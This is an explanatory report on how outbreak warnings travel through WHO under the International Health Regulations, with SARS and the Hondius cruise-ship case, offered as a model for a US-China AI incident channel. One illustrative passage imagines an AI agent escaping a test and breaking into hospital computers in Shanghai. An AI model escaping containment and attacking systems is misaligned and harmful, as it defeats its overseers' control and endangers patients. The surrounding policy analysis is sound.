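# WHO outbreak notification and pathogen data sharing between rival states as a precedent for AI warnings

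## How outbreak warnings travel through WHO, and why AI policy looks to them

In outbreak notification, a government warns other countries through the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, that a disease on its territory could spread beyond it. The legally binding International Health Regulations (IHR) govern these warnings. According to WHO's *International health regulations*, they cover any public health event or emergency that could cross borders. By December 2025 the IHR had 197 states parties, including some that have no diplomatic relations with each other, such as Iran and Israel. Countries also share viruses and their genetic data, which laboratories need to make tests and vaccines.

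In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's list of results from President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, gives the agreement one sentence and does not specify which offices would run the channel or what would count as an incident. The two governments distrust each other, and they will have to work out who calls whom, about what, and how the receiving side can tell whether a message is true. Health officials have long dealt with these problems. Public health is one of the few fields, along with nuclear accidents, in which rivals have exchanged urgent technical warnings through an international body, though with some bad failures. The question is which parts of the health warning system could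 carry AI warnings between rival countries, and which work only because the subject is disease.

### Who runs WHO, and what it cannot do

WHO had 194 member states at the start of 2026. Their delegations meet as the World Health Assembly, whose main functions, according to WHO's *World Health Assembly*, are to set the organisation's policies, appoint its head, the Director-General, and approve its budget. Member governments therefore appoint the official who may have to press one of them for answers if it stays silent.

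Governments also supply most of the money. Each member pays dues based mainly on the size of its economy, but WHO says these make up less than 20% of its total budget. The rest is voluntary funding from governments, foundations, companies and other UN bodies, and in 2022–2023 donors tied 87% of it tightly to particular programmes. WHO's leadership can therefore freely allocate about a quarter of its income at most. To change this, the Assembly raised dues by 20% in May 2025, as a step towards having them cover half of the core budget by 2030–2031 (WHO, 2025). At the same meeting it approved a two-year budget of $4.2 billion, down from the $5.3 billion originally planned.

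The United States, which is to share an AI channel with China, was for decades WHO's largest funder but has stopped paying altogether. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the government announced on 22 January 2026 that it had left WHO and pulled out all its staff. It blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, a failure to reform, and an inability to show independence from "the inappropriate political influence of WHO member states". Whether the exit is legally complete is in dispute. Health Policy Watch reported that the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told WHO's Executive Board that the drafters of its constitution had deliberately left out a withdrawal clause. When the United States joined, Congress reserved the right to leave on condition that the country paid its debts first, and the dues for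 2025 alone came to $130.3 million. China now pays the most in dues, although its voluntary donations were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

WHO has little power over a government that does not report an outbreak. Suppose its staff hear of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in a country that has reported nothing. They can ask the government about it, and the IHR oblige the government to answer. They can also offer help in assessing the danger, including a team of experts on the spot, but WHO cannot send the team without the government's consent. If the government refuses help and the risk is large enough, WHO may tell other states what it knows while it keeps urging the government to accept. WHO can do little beyond that, because the IHR set no fine or sanction for staying silent and countries may ignore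 the measures WHO recommends during an emergency.

Some governments have tried to strengthen the rules. When states negotiated the most recent amendments, adopted in 2024, the United States and the European Union wanted a mechanism to check compliance. They got a committee of states parties whose job is to help countries carry out the rules and learn from each other. Eleven governments still rejected the amendments. Seven did so only until their parliaments could approve them, but Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States apparently did so because they saw the IHR as interfering with their sovereignty. The weakness of the rules is plausibly part of the reason so many states accept them, since a government gives up little by joining. The same weakness leaves WHO dependent on what governments choose to tell it, and on what other people tell it when governments do not.

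WHO does have the power to issue warnings. Its Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm under the IHR, even over the objection of the country where the outbreak is happening. The Director-General must first consult that government. If they do not agree within 48 hours, a committee of outside experts gives advice, and the Director-General then decides.

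### The path of a warning

A warning that goes as the drafters of the IHR intended passes through five steps.

1. Someone detects an event. This is usually a doctor, a hospital or a laboratory that notices an odd illness or an unusual number of cases. The IHR require every state to keep up the ability to do this, from the local clinic to the national ministry, though many countries have struggled to pay for it. Sometimes the first to notice is another country, because a sick traveller has landed there.

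2. The government notifies WHO. Officials run the event through the decision instrument, a flowchart annexed to the IHR, to see whether they must report it. If so, the message goes through the National IHR Focal Point, the office in each country that WHO must be able to reach at all hours.

3. WHO verifies. Its staff also pick up reports from other sources, such as newspapers, doctors or foreign governments. When one of these looks serious, WHO asks the government concerned to confirm or deny it.

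4. WHO alerts others. It can send information to all states in confidence, and for the gravest events the Director-General can raise the public alarm. Since September 2025 there has been a level above the PHEIC, the pandemic emergency, for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so.

5. Laboratories exchange samples and sequences, so that scientists elsewhere can identify the pathogen, build tests for it and start on vaccines.

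Real outbreaks do not always follow this order. Verification often comes before notification because WHO hears a rumour before the government reports anything. A laboratory may also publish a sequence before any official has spoken. The order still helps show where a warning got stuck.

The affected government takes part in steps two, three and four. It decides whether to notify, it answers the request for verification, and WHO must consult it before passing the information on. The IHR also protect governments that report. WHO may use a notification for its own assessment, but it may not make the information generally available to other states until a further condition is met, such as a PHEIC, confirmed international spread, or evidence that the country cannot contain the outbreak by itself. This gives a government that fears for its tourism and exports a reason to talk to WHO early, but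 other countries may learn of the danger somewhat later than they would like.

The fifth step falls mostly outside the IHR. A government that has notified an event must keep sending "public health information", including case numbers, the measures it has taken and, where possible, laboratory results, but it has no express duty to share the virus or its sequence. Countries have built separate arrangements for influenza. For other dangerous pathogens, they are still negotiating a system called Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS). The working group had finished its eighth meeting by 18 September 2026, when WHO published *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026).

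### From a short list of diseases to any event

The current system is fairly recent. In 1951 WHO's members adopted the International Sanitary Regulations, which combined older conventions and were renamed the International Health Regulations in 1969. They covered only a few named diseases, and by 1981 the list was down to cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments did not have to report new diseases to WHO. SARS, a new respiratory disease, exposed this gap in 2003, and in 2005 the World Health Assembly rewrote the rules. They now cover any event that could spread disease between countries, whatever its cause, and allow WHO to act on information from sources other than governments. Amendments adopted in 2024 kept that design. They added a "pandemic emergency" category, required each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the rules, and included provisions, sought by developing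 countries, for fairer access to vaccines and medicines. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 except in the countries that rejected them, so states now operate under slightly different versions of the rules.

Since 1952, a network of laboratories now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS) has passed flu viruses and data between countries. The network predates the modern duty to report by half a century, and vaccine makers rely on its work when they update the yearly flu vaccine.

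### Samples and sequences

A sample is physical material containing the virus, such as fluid from a patient's throat or a frozen tube of virus grown in a laboratory. A sequence is the order of the chemical letters in the virus's genome, which a machine reads and a computer stores as text. The sequence of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is about 30,000 letters long, so it fits easily in an email.

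With only a virus's genetic sequence, scientists can compare it with known viruses, design a diagnostic test and begin designing some kinds of vaccine, without handling anything infectious. With a physical sample, they can grow the virus and study how it behaves. They can also check whether the new test detects it, whether antibodies from vaccinated people block it and whether existing drugs stop it. A well-equipped laboratory can now rebuild some viruses from their sequences, but this takes skill and time, and a real sample remains the surest check.

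Pathogen samples and genetic sequences also travel differently, and this matters more for relations between states. A sample needs cold storage, special packaging, permits and a receiving laboratory that can handle it safely. The country that sends it knows who received it and can attach conditions. Anyone can copy a sequence in seconds, and once it is on an open database, the country it came from cannot withdraw it and may never learn which companies used it. Countries that supply samples or sequences have therefore asked for a share of the vaccines, medicines or money that others make with them, which is known as benefit sharing. A government may have much less to bargain with once the sequence is public.

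### Relay bodies, direct channels and AI warnings

WHO acts as a relay body for outbreak warnings. A relay body is an international organisation that receives a warning from one state or company and passes it to others. The alternative is a direct channel between two governments or institutions.

The United States now plans to exchange outbreak information through deals with individual countries instead of through WHO, though Fortune (2026) noted that officials gave no specifics on how many such deals existed. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, told Fortune that he did not expect more than a couple of dozen countries to agree. He mainly doubted that China, where many new viruses first turn up, would be one of them: "is China going to sign a contract with the United States?" Eight months later China did agree to a direct channel with the United States, but it covers AI, so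 Gostin could still be right about disease data. The channel's published text does not commit either side to report anything in particular.

When many countries need the same warning, a relay body such as WHO requires far fewer lines of communication than direct contact. Linking 197 states in pairs would take 19,306 lines, while a relay needs 197. WHO can also ask a government about a newspaper report as a routine request, whereas the same question from a rival would sound like an accusation. But a relay works only while both rivals accept it, and the American complaint about political influence, fair or not, was about whether the United States could accept WHO in that role. If a warning concerns only two countries, one direct line between them is enough, and no third party can delay or leak the message. However, another country in danger that has no line of its own hears nothing unless one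 of the two chooses to tell it.

The planned AI channel between Washington and Beijing is a direct one, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November as an alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two governments have little regular contact on AI to build on. A few weeks before the September agreement, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) noted that their last official dialogue on AI had taken place in May 2024.

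An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. An AI warning is an urgent message that an AI system, or something learned about one, could cause serious harm in another country. Suppose a company in California finds that one of its AI agents, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, has escaped from a test and is breaking into hospital computers in Shanghai. The break-ins are the incident, and the warning is a message telling the Chinese authorities what the program does, how to recognise it and how to lock it out. A warning can also come before any harm, for example if the company catches the program before it reaches anyone but then learns that Chinese hospitals run the same software.

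## What a government must report, and how fast

The US-Chinese agreement on AI incidents leaves open what either side must report and how soon. For disease, governments have agreed on both in writing. The current rules are in *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the circular WHO used to send the amended regulations to every government. Articles 4 to 8 contain the main reporting duties. Annex 1 lists the abilities a country needs to meet them, and Annex 2 contains the decision instrument.

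### From the clinic to Geneva

Under Article 4, a state's National IHR Focal Point sends urgent messages to WHO and gathers information from the rest of the government, including clinics, ports and border posts. China gave this role to its Ministry of Health when the current rules took effect. WHO runs matching contact points, and the two sides must confirm each other's contact details every year.

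The duties begin before any outbreak. Under Article 5 and Annex 1, a state must be able to detect disease or death above the expected level anywhere on its territory. Local health workers report what they know to the next level immediately. Regional officials, where a country has them, confirm the report and send it to the national government if it is urgent. National officials must be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours. States had five years to build these capacities and could ask for two extensions of up to two years each. For most states the IHR took effect in June 2007, so the last possible extension ended in 2016.

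Once national officials have assessed an event, Article 6 of the International Health Regulations gives them 24 hours to notify WHO if it "may constitute" a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The Director-General, not the national government, decides whether it is one. Officials must also report any health measures they have taken in response.

If everyone keeps to these limits, WHO is notified within 72 hours of the report reaching the capital. But the limits leave room for delay. Annex 1 requires a country to be able to assess a report within 48 hours, which is not the same as a deadline for each assessment, and the 24 hours start only when the assessment ends. A government waiting for one more laboratory result can argue that its assessment is unfinished and the 24 hours have not started. Neither limit covers the time before a report reaches the capital, which could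 be weeks if a rural clinic mistakes the first deaths for ordinary pneumonia.

After notifying WHO, a government must keep sending it information. Besides case numbers and laboratory results, this includes, where possible, how the government defines a case, the source of the risk and what is helping the disease spread. The government must also report any difficulties it has and the help it needs. WHO therefore has grounds to keep asking questions after the notification.

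Article 7 requires a government to give WHO all relevant public health information if it has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may constitute a PHEIC. This applies "irrespective of origin or source", so it includes possible laboratory accidents and attacks. Under Article 8, a government should also keep WHO informed and consult it about events that do not require notification, especially those about which officials know too little to complete the flowchart. WHO keeps these consultations as confidential as notifications.

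Under Article 9, a state must also tell WHO within 24 hours, "as far as practicable", when it finds evidence of a risk outside its territory, such as a sick traveller or contaminated goods arriving from abroad. When the United States accepted the 2005 rules, it said it would not consider a notification practicable if it undermined the ability of its armed forces to operate effectively. It also declared that the duty to notify covers deliberate releases of biological, chemical or radioactive material. Iran objected to both statements, arguing that most governments had rejected these positions during the negotiations and that the first put American interests above the treaty. The two hostile states still joined the same reporting system, despite disagreeing publicly about what it required them to report.

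### The decision instrument

Officials start with two lists of diseases. They must notify WHO of even a single case of a disease on the first list, which consists of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. The second list contains diseases that have spread quickly between countries before, and officials must always take these through the flowchart. They are cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg, and diseases of special concern in a particular country or region, such as dengue. A country that sees cholera every year may therefore not have to report a few cases to WHO.

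Any other event of potential international concern also goes through the flowchart, including one with no known cause. Officials answer four questions, and Annex 2 supplies examples to help them:

1. Is the public health impact serious? It is if the cases or deaths are many for that place, time or population, if the event could have a high impact (for instance, because hospital staff are falling ill), or if the country needs outside help.
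2. Is the event unusual or unexpected? Examples include an unknown cause, symptoms worse than doctors would expect, and the return of a disease the country had eliminated.
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread? Officials look for links to similar events abroad and for anything that could carry the disease across a border, such as a patient who travelled in the past month.
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions? Officials consider whether similar events led to restrictions before, whether suspect goods have been crossing borders, and whether foreign officials or journalists have been asking about the event.

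If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO. If not, officials reassess the event when they learn more.

An event can be notifiable before it has made many people ill, because a yes to any two of the four questions is enough. Suppose inspectors find a rare poison in grain that the country has already exported, and no one is sick yet. The country must still notify WHO, because the find is unusual and could lead to trade restrictions. Foreign attention can also make an event notifiable, since it counts toward the fourth question. If reporters abroad start asking about an outbreak that officials already consider unusual, the country will probably have to notify WHO.

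### A worked example: the Hondius

The cruise ship M/V Hondius left Argentina on 1 April 2026 with almost 150 people from 23 countries aboard, according to the Danish news report *WHO erklærer udbrud af hantavirus fra krydstogtskib overstået* (B.T., 2026). It was crossing the Atlantic that month from Ushuaia to Praia in Cape Verde (Corry, *Oceanwide Expeditions CEO responds to hantavirus incident*, 2026).

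On 2 May, WHO learned of a cluster of severe respiratory illness among the cruise ship's passengers. WHO received no reports of further deaths after that date, so all three people who died had died by then. WHO's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026) lists seven cases as of 4 May, two of them confirmed by laboratories as hantavirus, a family of viruses that people usually catch from rodents. One patient was critically ill and three had mild symptoms. By 4 May, investigators had also dated the start of the illnesses to between 6 and 28 April.

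The four questions are easy to answer from what was known on 2 May:

- **Serious impact: yes.** Three deaths among 147 people in a few weeks is a large number for so small a population.
- **Unusual or unexpected: yes.** The report described severe illness and did not name a cause. The hantavirus result two days later would not have changed the answer, because an infection that people normally get from rodents is a strange thing to find spreading on a ship.
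- **Risk of international spread: yes.** The patients were on an international voyage and their fellow passengers would soon go home to many countries.
- **Risk of travel restrictions: probably yes.** Ports have an obvious motive to turn such a ship away. But with three yes answers already, nobody needed to settle this one.

The outbreak turned out to be small. The cause was Andes virus, a hantavirus found mainly in Argentina and Chile that can occasionally pass from person to person. Health workers followed more than 600 of the patients' contacts in 33 countries and territories, according to IANS's *Hantavirus Cruise Ship Crew Completes Quarantine* (2026). ABC News' *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship over after last contact completes quarantine* (2026) reported that no new cases had appeared since 25 May. When WHO declared the outbreak over on 2 July, there had been 13 cases, 12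 of them laboratory-confirmed, and the same three deaths (WHO, *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations*, 2026). WHO had rated the risk to the global population as low from its first notice, but the notification was still right because on 2 May no one could have known how many more passengers would fall ill.

It is harder to say whether the warning came on time. Twenty-six days passed between the first known illness and the report to WHO, but the IHR set no deadline that runs from the first illness, and one sick passenger with a fever would probably not have produced two yes answers. The setting also complicates the question, because Article 6 covers events within a state's territory, and a ship in mid-ocean is not clearly in any state's territory. The IHR deal with this partly by requiring states to report imported cases and partly by letting ports require a health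 form from arriving ships. On that form, the captain must state whether anyone on board has died other than by accident and whether more passengers than expected have been ill. Between ports, then, the system depends heavily on the captain and the ship's doctor.

### Do officials classify the same event alike?

The Hondius was an easy case. *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of harder ones. The researchers invited 193 Focal Points to judge ten invented events, and 142 did so. For each event, the officials answered the four questions and decided whether to notify. Seven outside experts did the same, and the researchers treated an answer as correct when at least five of them agreed on it.

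The Focal Points did well with events that needed reporting. Typically, 82% of them agreed with the experts on the five events the experts considered notifiable, but only 51% agreed on the four the experts would not have reported, about what a coin toss would produce. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals. Officials agreed readily about a SARS-like illness that was killing health workers, but split over a moderate rise in dengue cases and over a hospital infection that resisted every antibiotic.

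Many officials also ignored the rule that two yes answers require notification. About 64% of Focal Points broke it at least once, and it was broken in 15% of all assessments. They usually erred towards not reporting. Respondents found at least two criteria met in 71% of cases but called only 66% of cases notifiable. When they gave only their personal opinion, the share fell to 62%. The differences are small, but they suggest that the flowchart leads officials to report some events they otherwise would not.

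Ten invented events are too few to measure accuracy well, so *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) used 175 real ones from a published list of new or growing infections. One investigator applied the instrument's four questions to each event, using only information available at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern. The instrument flagged 44 of the 46 that had been and 80 of the 129 that had not, so nearly two in three reports would have been false alarms.

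The experts in this test used the same four criteria to decide what had been of international concern, so the results show how well an official can predict the experts' answers but not whether these are the best four questions to ask. The investigator's early view matched the experts' later one 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions and 81% of the time on international spread, but only 58% on whether the event was unusual and 50% on whether it was serious. Edelstein and colleagues considered the false alarms acceptable because so few events were missed, provided that the number of notifications stayed low.

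The available evidence suggests that reporting stayed low. Haustein and colleagues cited a WHO audit that found Focal Points "are not yet a major source of early information to WHO on events". Of the officials they surveyed, 18% had not used the flowchart in the past year and another 51% had used it less than once a month. The researchers concluded that the flowchart was probably not the obstacle, because the same officials recognised most notifiable events when they read about them. The researchers suspected weak surveillance, poor communication within governments, and politics.

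Another survey from the same months supports part of that explanation. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, interviewed 29 Focal Points and then received online answers from 133. Nearly nine in ten considered the 24-hour limit reasonable. But 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying, which officials in the interviews said made delays inevitable. When asked about talking to WHO early, 28% worried about unnecessary media attention, 25% about alarming their own government and 18% about needless travel or trade restrictions. More worried about alarming a neighbouring government when talking to that neighbour (31%) than when talking to WHO (16%). This is modest evidence that an intermediary makes an early warning easier to give, although 42% had none of the listed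 worries about WHO.

The rules are broad in scope, but the same survey found that many Focal Points lacked data from some agencies outside the health sector. Nearly all received data from health agencies, but only 17% received any from national security agencies and 6% from energy agencies. Fewer than a third had access to data on radioactive spills. Even a Focal Point that is on duty around the clock may have nothing to report if other ministries don't share their data.

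Both surveys have a serious weakness because they recorded what officials believed or claimed they would do when they faced no pressure from ministers and no risk to exports. The results are good evidence that officials understand the instrument, but much weaker evidence of how governments behave when a report would hurt them. The surveys are also more than 15 years old.

### Vague criteria or a fixed list

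Critics of the instrument fairly object that "serious", "unusual" and "significant risk" have no numbers attached, and in the first study officials often split almost evenly over how to apply them. This vagueness also helps a government that would prefer to stay silent. If it decides that an outbreak is not serious and is unlikely to spread, outsiders will find it hard to prove otherwise until the disease has spread. About half of the Focal Points surveyed by Anema and colleagues wanted thresholds for particular diseases, such as a number of cases above which an outbreak counts as serious.

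The argument against thresholds is that they work only for diseases people already know. The short list in the older rules did not cover SARS when it appeared. Haustein and colleagues, who found much of the disagreement, still considered the broad scope a major strength because it covers threats nobody has foreseen. They recommended clearer definitions and more worked examples. Edelstein and colleagues came to a similar view and would tighten the first two questions only if false alarms became a burden.

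The current design is partly a compromise. Governments have no discretion over the four diseases on the short list, but they use the questions to judge everything else. This seems right, because a false alarm takes WHO staff some hours to deal with and a missed outbreak can kill many people. The argument would be weaker if reports were frequent or if each one did real damage to the country that sent it. Both conditions matter to anyone borrowing the design, as some proposals for AI escalation criteria do.

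### What the 2024 amendments changed, and for whom

The latest amendments made the duty to report somewhat firmer without altering its structure. Governments added clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause to Annex 2 as an example of what must go through the flowchart. That describes the first reports of COVID-19 and the Hondius outbreak. Under Article 8, a government now "should" consult WHO about unclear events, rather than "may".

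The other changes concern who is responsible. The new coordinating body in each state, the National IHR Authority, works alongside the Focal Point, which remains WHO's point of contact. One office may do both jobs. States must also adjust their laws or administration where the two bodies' work requires it. These changes could help with the slow clearances that Focal Points complained about, but only if the new authority has enough standing to overrule other ministries, and the IHR leave its standing to each country.

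Governments created the committee on implementation in place of a compliance mechanism. It must meet at least every two years, decide by consensus, and be "non-adversarial, non-punitive". A state could raise a general problem there, such as late reporting, but the committee cannot rule that a particular government broke its duty.

The two time limits, the four questions and the rule of two yes answers stayed the same. There are still no penalties, which One Health Trust (2011), a research organisation, had linked to the system's dependence on nations' self-interest. If one state accuses another of breaking the rules, the two are to negotiate, and they may jointly ask the Director-General to help settle the matter. Arbitration binds only states that have agreed to it.

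The amendments do not bind the eleven governments that rejected them. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so pending approval by their parliaments. Some governments apparently objected on grounds of sovereignty, including the United States, even though it had started this round of amendments in January 2022 with a broad package of its own proposals. WHO also received reservations, by which a state accepts the amendments except for certain parts. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had refused an earlier change that shortened the timetable, so the date the amendments took effect for them was a year later, in September 2026.

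These differences have mattered little so far. Argentina, where the Hondius began its voyage, still has the older text, but that text already covered events of unknown cause, so the result would have been the same. Whether the United States still has to notify WHO of an outbreak within 24 hours is open to argument. It kept the 2005 wording when it rejected the amendments, and then announced that it had left WHO. The closing articles of the IHR let a country outside WHO join the rules and later withdraw from them, but they do not cover a member that leaves the organisation.

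## Unofficial reports and verification, from SARS in 2003 to Irkutsk in 2026

A duty to notify does little to make a reluctant government report an outbreak. Villarreal (2022), in *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State*, dates the first binding duty to a conference in Dresden in 1893, and delegates of that era already feared "prejudices against commercial interests". The 1951 regulations set a 24-hour limit for reporting six diseases. According to Villarreal, governments still conceal outbreaks mainly because officials fear looking ineffective, some states publish little about their own conduct, and other countries may overreact. In 2003, SARS, which China had played down, spread to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada through a Hong Kong hotel. Governments then gave WHO the right to act on reports that did not come from governments.

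### SARS

The first known SARS patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in the Chinese province of Guangdong. Over the next two months, doctors in the province saw more and more cases of a pneumonia that antibiotics did not cure and that often struck hospital staff. China did not have to tell WHO, since the old regulations did not cover new diseases. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, Chinese rules also made an epidemic a state secret until the health ministry chose to announce it. When experts finished a report on the new pneumonia in late January 2003, it went to the province marked "top secret", and for three days no official authorized to open it was available.

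On 8 February 2003, people in Guangdong sent a text message about a deadly flu in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, some 40 million times. Two days later, WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange contagious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in a week. On 11 February the health ministry told WHO that there was an outbreak. Guangdong officials reported 305 cases and five deaths since mid-November, and the ministry soon added that the outbreak was coming under control. The email had exaggerated the deaths many times over, but a disease that doctors could not identify was killing people.

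The outbreak was not under control. On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangzhou checked into the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong, already ill. At least 16 other guests and visitors on his floor caught the disease, and some of them flew on to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. In Hanoi, a hospital asked Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor, to examine one of them. Urbani recognised that the illness was new, warned WHO and helped the hospital organise its defences. He died of the disease on 29 March.

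WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, after hospital workers in Hanoi and Hong Kong fell ill. Three days later it named the disease severe acute respiratory syndrome, called it a worldwide threat and told travellers and airlines which symptoms to look for. The regulations then in force did not provide for either step. On 26 March, days after a WHO team arrived in Beijing, China raised the Guangdong figures to 792 cases and 31 deaths. The new count covered almost three more weeks, to the end of February, which accounts for some of the increase but probably not for a sixfold rise in deaths.

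Officials then undercounted cases in Beijing as well. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that the city had 12 cases and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital, knew from colleagues that another military hospital alone had 60 patients and seven deaths. He wrote to two television stations, which did not use his letter, and on 8 April the American magazine Time published his account. Military hospitals did not report to the city's health officials, so the official figures could leave out their patients. A week after the article, WHO experts got into those hospitals and estimated that Beijing might have 200 cases, when the official count was 37. On 20 April the government announced 339 confirmed cases in the city, and the Communist Party removed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, from their party posts.

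Each of these three disclosures followed a question or a leak from outside the reporting chain. Outsiders may not have forced them, because China's new leaders, who had taken over the government in March, may have wanted to show that they were in charge. But nothing suggests that the official channel alone would have produced the figures as quickly.

WHO announced on 5 July that the last known chain of infection had been broken. Its final count was 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths in 29 countries and territories, with about two thirds of the cases in mainland China. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member because Beijing claims it, had several hundred cases. For the first weeks it got help mainly from the United States, and WHO sent experts only in May. A body that relays outbreak warnings but admits only states can exclude people over a political dispute, even while the disease is spreading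 among them.

### Where WHO hears of outbreaks

Three networks outside the official channel mattered in 2003. The oldest is ProMED, an email list started in 1994 and run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases. Volunteers and part-time specialists read reports from doctors, travellers and newspapers, add a comment and send them to anyone who subscribes. On 10 February 2003 ProMED published a question from an American doctor about a third-hand rumour, heard through a teachers' chat room, that hospitals in Guangzhou were closing and people were dying.

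The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) is a Canadian government service that scans news media by computer and has analysts read what it finds. On 27 November 2002, within two weeks of the first SARS case, it picked up a Chinese-language report of a flu outbreak in Guangdong. GPHIN was then the source of about 40% of the outbreaks that WHO was verifying each year, but its analysts worked mainly in English and French, and the full text went untranslated for weeks. WHO asked Beijing about influenza in December and was told that flu activity was normal. That answer may have been accurate, but WHO had asked about the wrong disease.

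The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which WHO set up in 2000, mainly sends help. Its members are laboratories, universities, public health institutes and aid organisations that lend WHO their experts. During SARS it allowed WHO to send people to Hanoi, Hong Kong and Beijing within days, which WHO's own staff was too small to do alone. These experts also gave WHO information, because they saw patients and records for themselves.

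WHO has long said that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. It now runs a scanning platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which national health agencies also use. University groups have built others, such as EPIWATCH, an AI system from the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Researchers there used it in their paper *Epidemic Signals of Mycoplasma Pneumonia outbreaks in 2023 and early 2024*.

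The older services have had trouble staying in operation. Canadian managers shifted GPHIN's analysts towards domestic work in 2019, and its international alerts stopped for more than a year, including the first months of COVID-19. ProMED ran short of money in 2023, and many of its moderators stopped work in protest at its parent society's handling of the shortage. Few governments feel responsible for funding a service used mainly to expose what other governments have not reported.

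Unofficial reports are also noisy. In spring 2025, posts about Russians coughing up blood and testing negative for common viruses spread widely on social media, and Healthbeat's guest essay *Reports of ‘Disease X’?* (2025) used them to show readers how to think about such rumours. Computers can collect thousands of these reports a day, but someone still has to decide which ones to ask a government about, and the government then has to answer.

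### How laboratories identified the virus

On 17 March 2003 WHO asked 11 laboratories in nine countries to work together to find the cause of SARS, a discovery they would ordinarily have competed to make. WHO had them speak by telephone every day and post their results on a closed website, including microscope pictures, fragments of genetic code and instructions for tests. They also sent each other patient samples so that one laboratory could check another's finding on the same material.

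The pooling helped because early results pointed in several directions. Some groups found traces of a metapneumovirus, which causes respiratory infections, and a senior scientist in Beijing had announced in February that the cause was chlamydia, a type of bacterium. In the week after 17 March, laboratories in Hong Kong, the United States and Germany each found a coronavirus, a kind of virus that until then had mostly given people colds. To test whether it caused the disease or was only present in patients, scientists in Rotterdam infected monkeys with it. The monkeys developed a similar pneumonia, and the scientists recovered the same virus from them. WHO announced the result on 16 April, a month after the work began. By then the network had 13 laboratories in ten countries, and China had joined.

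Chinese scientists could have identified the SARS coronavirus before the WHO network did. Science magazine reported later in 2003 that researchers at a military institute in Beijing had seen coronavirus particles in late February. They did not press the finding because it contradicted the senior scientist who had announced that chlamydia was the cause. The WHO network had no such hierarchy, and its members could contradict each other on the next morning's call. But the network depended on hospitals in Hong Kong, Vietnam and elsewhere being willing to share samples.

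### What the 2005 rules took from SARS

In May 2003, before the SARS epidemic was over, the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to take account of reports from sources other than official notifications. The 2005 International Health Regulations made this permanent in Articles 9 to 11.

Article 9 lets WHO use reports from any source. WHO must assess them by normal scientific standards, take them to the government concerned, and seek verification before acting on them. It must also tell states what it has received, and may keep the source secret only where that is "duly justified". A doctor in Jiang Yanyong's position would therefore have no automatic right to anonymity, although WHO could probably justify granting it.

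Under Article 10, a government must send at least a first reply or an acknowledgement within 24 hours of a request for verification, along with whatever public health information it has on the event. It must then supply the same kind of details as a government that has notified. The article also allows WHO to tell other states when a government refuses WHO's offer of help. In 2022 the United States proposed requiring WHO to inform other states if a government did not accept the offer within 48 hours, but governments left this limit out of the 2024 amendments.

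Under Article 11, WHO sends states, in confidence, the information they need to protect themselves. The article restricts the sharing of what a government tells WHO through a notification or an early consultation, and of reports of risks found in other countries. WHO can lift these restrictions in the cases already described, and also when the movement of people or goods requires immediate international measures. Once WHO has told other states about an event, it may also tell the public if reports of the event are already circulating and people need reliable information.

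The list of protected information leaves out what WHO learns from newspapers and what a government says when WHO asks about those reports. A government that comes forward therefore gets more confidentiality than one that waits to be asked, which looks like a deliberate reward for early reporting. The reward is probably weak, because the publicity a government fears has usually started by the time WHO asks about a newspaper story, and a government that expects to keep a story out of the newspapers does not need WHO's confidentiality.

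Verification also takes time and discourages candour. WHO must first ask the government with the most to hide, which alerts it that someone has talked. The drafters accepted this because WHO would otherwise spread false rumours about its own members, and because it usually needs the government's cooperation afterwards. The arrangement works if the government knows that staying silent will hurt it more than answering.

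### How fast outbreaks come to light

Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, used the outbreak notices that WHO published from 1996 to 2009 to examine whether the world had become quicker at finding outbreaks. They estimated when each outbreak started, when someone recognised it and when the public first heard. The typical delay between start and discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 days in 2009, and the delay before the public heard fell from 40 days to 19.

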